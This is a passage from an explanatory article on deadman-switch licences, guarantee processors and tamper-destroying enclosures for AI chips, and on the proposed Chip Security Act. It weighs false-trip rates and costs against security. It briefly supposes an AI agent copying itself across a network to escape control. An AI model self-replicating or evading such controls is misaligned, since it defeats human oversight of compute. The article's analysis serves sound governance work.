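| 12 hours | 6 hours | 37% | 12 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 14% | 1 day |
| 2 days | 1 day | 1.8% | 2 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | About 1 in a million | 7 days |

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with backup channels such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. The figures support this, although the last one is too optimistic, because wars, earthquakes and legal disputes can cut off a data centre for weeks, and such long outages are more common than the exponential distribution implies. A week-long licence would still have few false trips from ordinary network faults. But it can't stop anything quickly, so it suits slow dangers, such as a smuggled chip or a broken treaty, much better than an AI agent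 that is copying itself across a network.

A long licence does not protect against a power cut, because every block's allowance returns to zero when the chip restarts. A site with 100,000 chips would then need a billion new licences. If the authoriser had spare capacity equal to its ordinary load of 230,000 licences a second, signing them would take about 72 minutes. At $3 per GPU-hour, the site would lose about $360,000 during the wait. The wait would be longer if the power cut had also taken down the network, as happened in San Francisco when Waymo's cars needed confirmation.

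Some data centres have no outside connection, for security. Petrie estimates that sending nonces means letting about 10 kilobytes out, which the site's security staff may not want to allow. If a staff member has to inspect the data and carry it out by hand, whether the chips keep running depends on that person's working hours.

The authoriser's staff can also be absent. During the US government shutdown of 2018–19, more than 80 security certificates for government websites expired because nobody renewed them, and some of the sites became unreachable. A regulator that issued chip licences would have to keep its licensing office open during a shutdown.

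### Losing the key

In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can later set it wrongly, but this also means nobody can replace it. If the authoriser lost every copy of the matching private key, it could never license those chips again, and they would all stop permanently.

Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different places, inside hardware designed to protect them. To prevent theft, he also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key, but requiring too many makes accidental loss more likely. Suppose five organisations each hold one share of a key, and each has a 1% chance of losing its share during the chips' lifetime. If all five shares are needed, the chance of losing the key is 4.9%. If any three are enough, it is about one in 100,000.

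Petrie also suggests giving each batch of chips its own key. This doesn't change the average number of chips lost if every key is equally likely to go missing, but it prevents one mistake from disabling every chip.

An expired key or certificate can also cause trouble. On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because a certificate for their software had expired. This also blocked the normal update system, so Oculus had to ask users to install a repair by hand. A licensed chip would need a way to receive repairs even when its licence isn't valid.

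### A processor that checks the rules

The designs so far stop a chip without examining its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate system, flexHEG, which adds a second processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. This "guarantee processor" can inspect the data and instructions that pass through and sign a statement, such as that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. The owner, a regulator or a group of states could also have it enforce rules by blocking the chip.

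Petrie and Aarne describe an early prototype that measures power use. A fuller version could replace the network card that connects the chip to others, which would avoid redesigning the chip. They estimate that a version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in advanced AI development, so no one could measure its false trips at full scale for years.

Petrie and Aarne set "infrequent false positives" as a design goal but give no number, so the goal would not meet IEC 61511's requirement to state a maximum rate of false trips.

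The error rate of the rule checks would depend on how the processor gets information about what the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne discuss four ways it could do this.

| Approach | How it works | Likely cause of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and audits | Auditors examine records of the work afterwards | An auditor misreads a record, but has time to ask |
| Automatic scanning | Software classifies ordinary programs as allowed or not | An unfamiliar program resembles a forbidden one |
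| Declared computations | The developer states what the program will do, and the processor checks | A harmless change makes the program differ from the declaration |
| Approved framework | Developers can use the chip only through a limited set of commands | The commands don't cover a legitimate new method |

Scanning requires the least work from developers, but it has all the problems of the detectors that try to recognise training runs. A mismatch between a program and its declaration is easier to define, and a developer can prevent one by updating the declaration. But this adds work every time the program changes, and AI researchers change their programs constantly.

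The guarantee processor has its own deadman's switch, which might, for example, block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months. If several states had to approve each update, a diplomatic quarrel could stop chips in all of them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose extending an update's lifetime when the parties disagree and keeping a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

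States that distrust each other might each want to supply a guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which two rival blocs each make one, and the device locks if the outputs don't match. Neither bloc can then secretly let a chip break the rules, but a fault in either processor locks the chip. If each processor has a 0.1% chance a year of a lasting fault, about 1% of chips would lock by mistake within five years. They also mention using three processors and taking a vote. The blocs would have to agree on who made the third, but if any two could outvote the other, only about 0.0075% of chips would lock by mistake in the same period, even without repairs.

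### An enclosure that can destroy the chip

FlexHEG also puts both processors in a sealed enclosure with sensors that detect tampering. If the sensors trip, the device erases its secret keys. It can also disable the AI chip permanently, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary when the owner might openly break an agreement and nobody could stop them.

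Banks have used smaller devices of this kind for decades to protect cryptographic keys, and the makers' instructions show that ordinary handling can set them off. IBM warns in its specifications for its cryptographic cards that temperatures outside the permitted range can trigger the tamper sensors and make a card permanently inoperable. The warning covers shipping and storage as well as use, so a cold delivery van could destroy a card before anyone installed it. IBM specified insulated boxes with gel packs for shipping. The instructions don't give a rate of false alarms.

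An AI chip would be harder to protect without false alarms. It can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out through air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne list temperature and its rate of change among the things that sensors could measure, but a failed coolant pump would change both quickly and could set off a false alarm. The sensors may also need a battery to work when the power is off, and someone has to decide what the device should do if that battery runs down in a warehouse.

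Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, which is again one-out-of-N voting. With 20 sensors per chip, each with a 0.01% chance of a false alarm per year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would destroy about 200 of them a year by mistake, worth $6 million at $30,000 each.

Whether that is too many depends on how much extra cost is acceptable. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers could accept an increase of at most 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations demand it. Suppose a chip loses its value evenly over five years, so that a chip destroyed by mistake has lost half its value on average. If false alarms destroyed 0.2% of chips a year, they would add about 0.5% to the cost of the chips, which is within both limits. If they destroyed 1% a year, they would add about 2.5%, which is over the 1–2% limit even before counting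 the price of the enclosure.

Repairs could also trip the halt, because a sensor can't distinguish opening the enclosure to replace a part from opening it to tamper. One enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop than one around each chip, but more parts inside it would fail. If 2% of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about seven in five years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the rack's enclosure.

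Destroying a chip permanently requires much stronger evidence of tampering than locking it temporarily. Suppose a correct response to tampering would prevent $1 million of harm. Under the cost rule, destroying a $30,000 chip is worthwhile once the probability of tampering passes about 2.9%. Locking the chip for a day while someone inspects it costs about $72 in lost computing, so a lock is worthwhile once the probability passes about 0.007%.

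Petrie and Aarne say that where inspectors can reach the chips, an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering may be enough. They also suggest protecting confidential data by having each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal and having staff investigate any chip that stops sending it. A false alarm would then lead to an inspection without destroying the chip.

### Would a kill switch be a gift to attackers?

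Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes such controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that any control officials can use is also a target for hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s that had a backdoor for officials and turned out to have security flaws. He also rejected the comparison with phones that can be erased remotely, because the phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

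The company had a commercial reason to say so, because customers who fear a hidden off-switch may buy from someone else, even if the fear is unfounded. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned it to answer claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

The researchers' designs answer part of Reber's objection. Petrie's blocks have no off command for an intruder to send, and the authoriser can only withhold the next licence. Petrie and colleagues keep flexHEG's tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also want the design to be open to public inspection, unlike the Clipper chip's. If licences lasted for days, there would be time to repair the licensing service after an attack before most chips stopped.

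But the designs move the single point of failure from the chip to the licensing service. Today an owner can restart a chip after a power cut without anyone's approval. With any of these licences, the owner would depend on an organisation that might be hacked, underfunded or hostile. Aarne and Petrie accept the concern about hostility, and advise against letting one bloc design the guarantee processor for another's chips. The designing bloc could deliberately put flaws in the licensing mechanism that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

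The case for these halts also comes from a fairly small group. Onni Aarne, for example, co-wrote both the Center for a New American Security's 2024 report and the flexHEG reports. Nvidia has more experience building chips than any of them, but it also has more to lose.

### Tracking chips without stopping them

In Congress, supporters of chip controls have largely avoided this dispute by asking for chips that can be located but not switched off. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced their main proposal, the Chip Security Act, on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

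Under the Chip Security Act, the mechanism would not have to be part of the chip. On-site audits would count, as would regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department would choose among these and other options, and criticises the bill for not requiring surprise inspections.

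Another option is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. But a busy network can delay the reply, so a chip that hasn't moved may fail the check.

Suppose a million exported chips each answer one check a day, and 0.1% of the replies arrive too late. If a failed check only produces a report, 1,000 chips a day need a second check. About one of them will fail again if the delays are independent. If a failed check stopped the chip, as in the location restrictions that Petrie and colleagues describe, 1,000 chips would stop every day. Waiting for a second failure would prevent most of those stops, but a faulty server would still stop every chip that relied on it.

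The bill treats a failed check as something to investigate. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under this version, companies might have to report chips that fail the check, but the rules must first allow them reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

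Huizenga's text also says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a limit on where the chip will work) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. But it doesn't quite ban such requirements. Within two years the Secretary would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then require some of them, so opponents could reasonably worry that a halt might come later. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, so the bill couldn't be used to stop an American developer's domestic data centre.

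The chip industry disputes whether even tracking would work. Its trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm his account. In December 2025, Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in.

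In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, and its supporters hoped to pass it as part of the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). If Huizenga's version became law that month, exported chips would need a tracking mechanism by December 2027. Records of failed location checks could then give the first large-scale evidence of how often chips that haven't moved fail the check.
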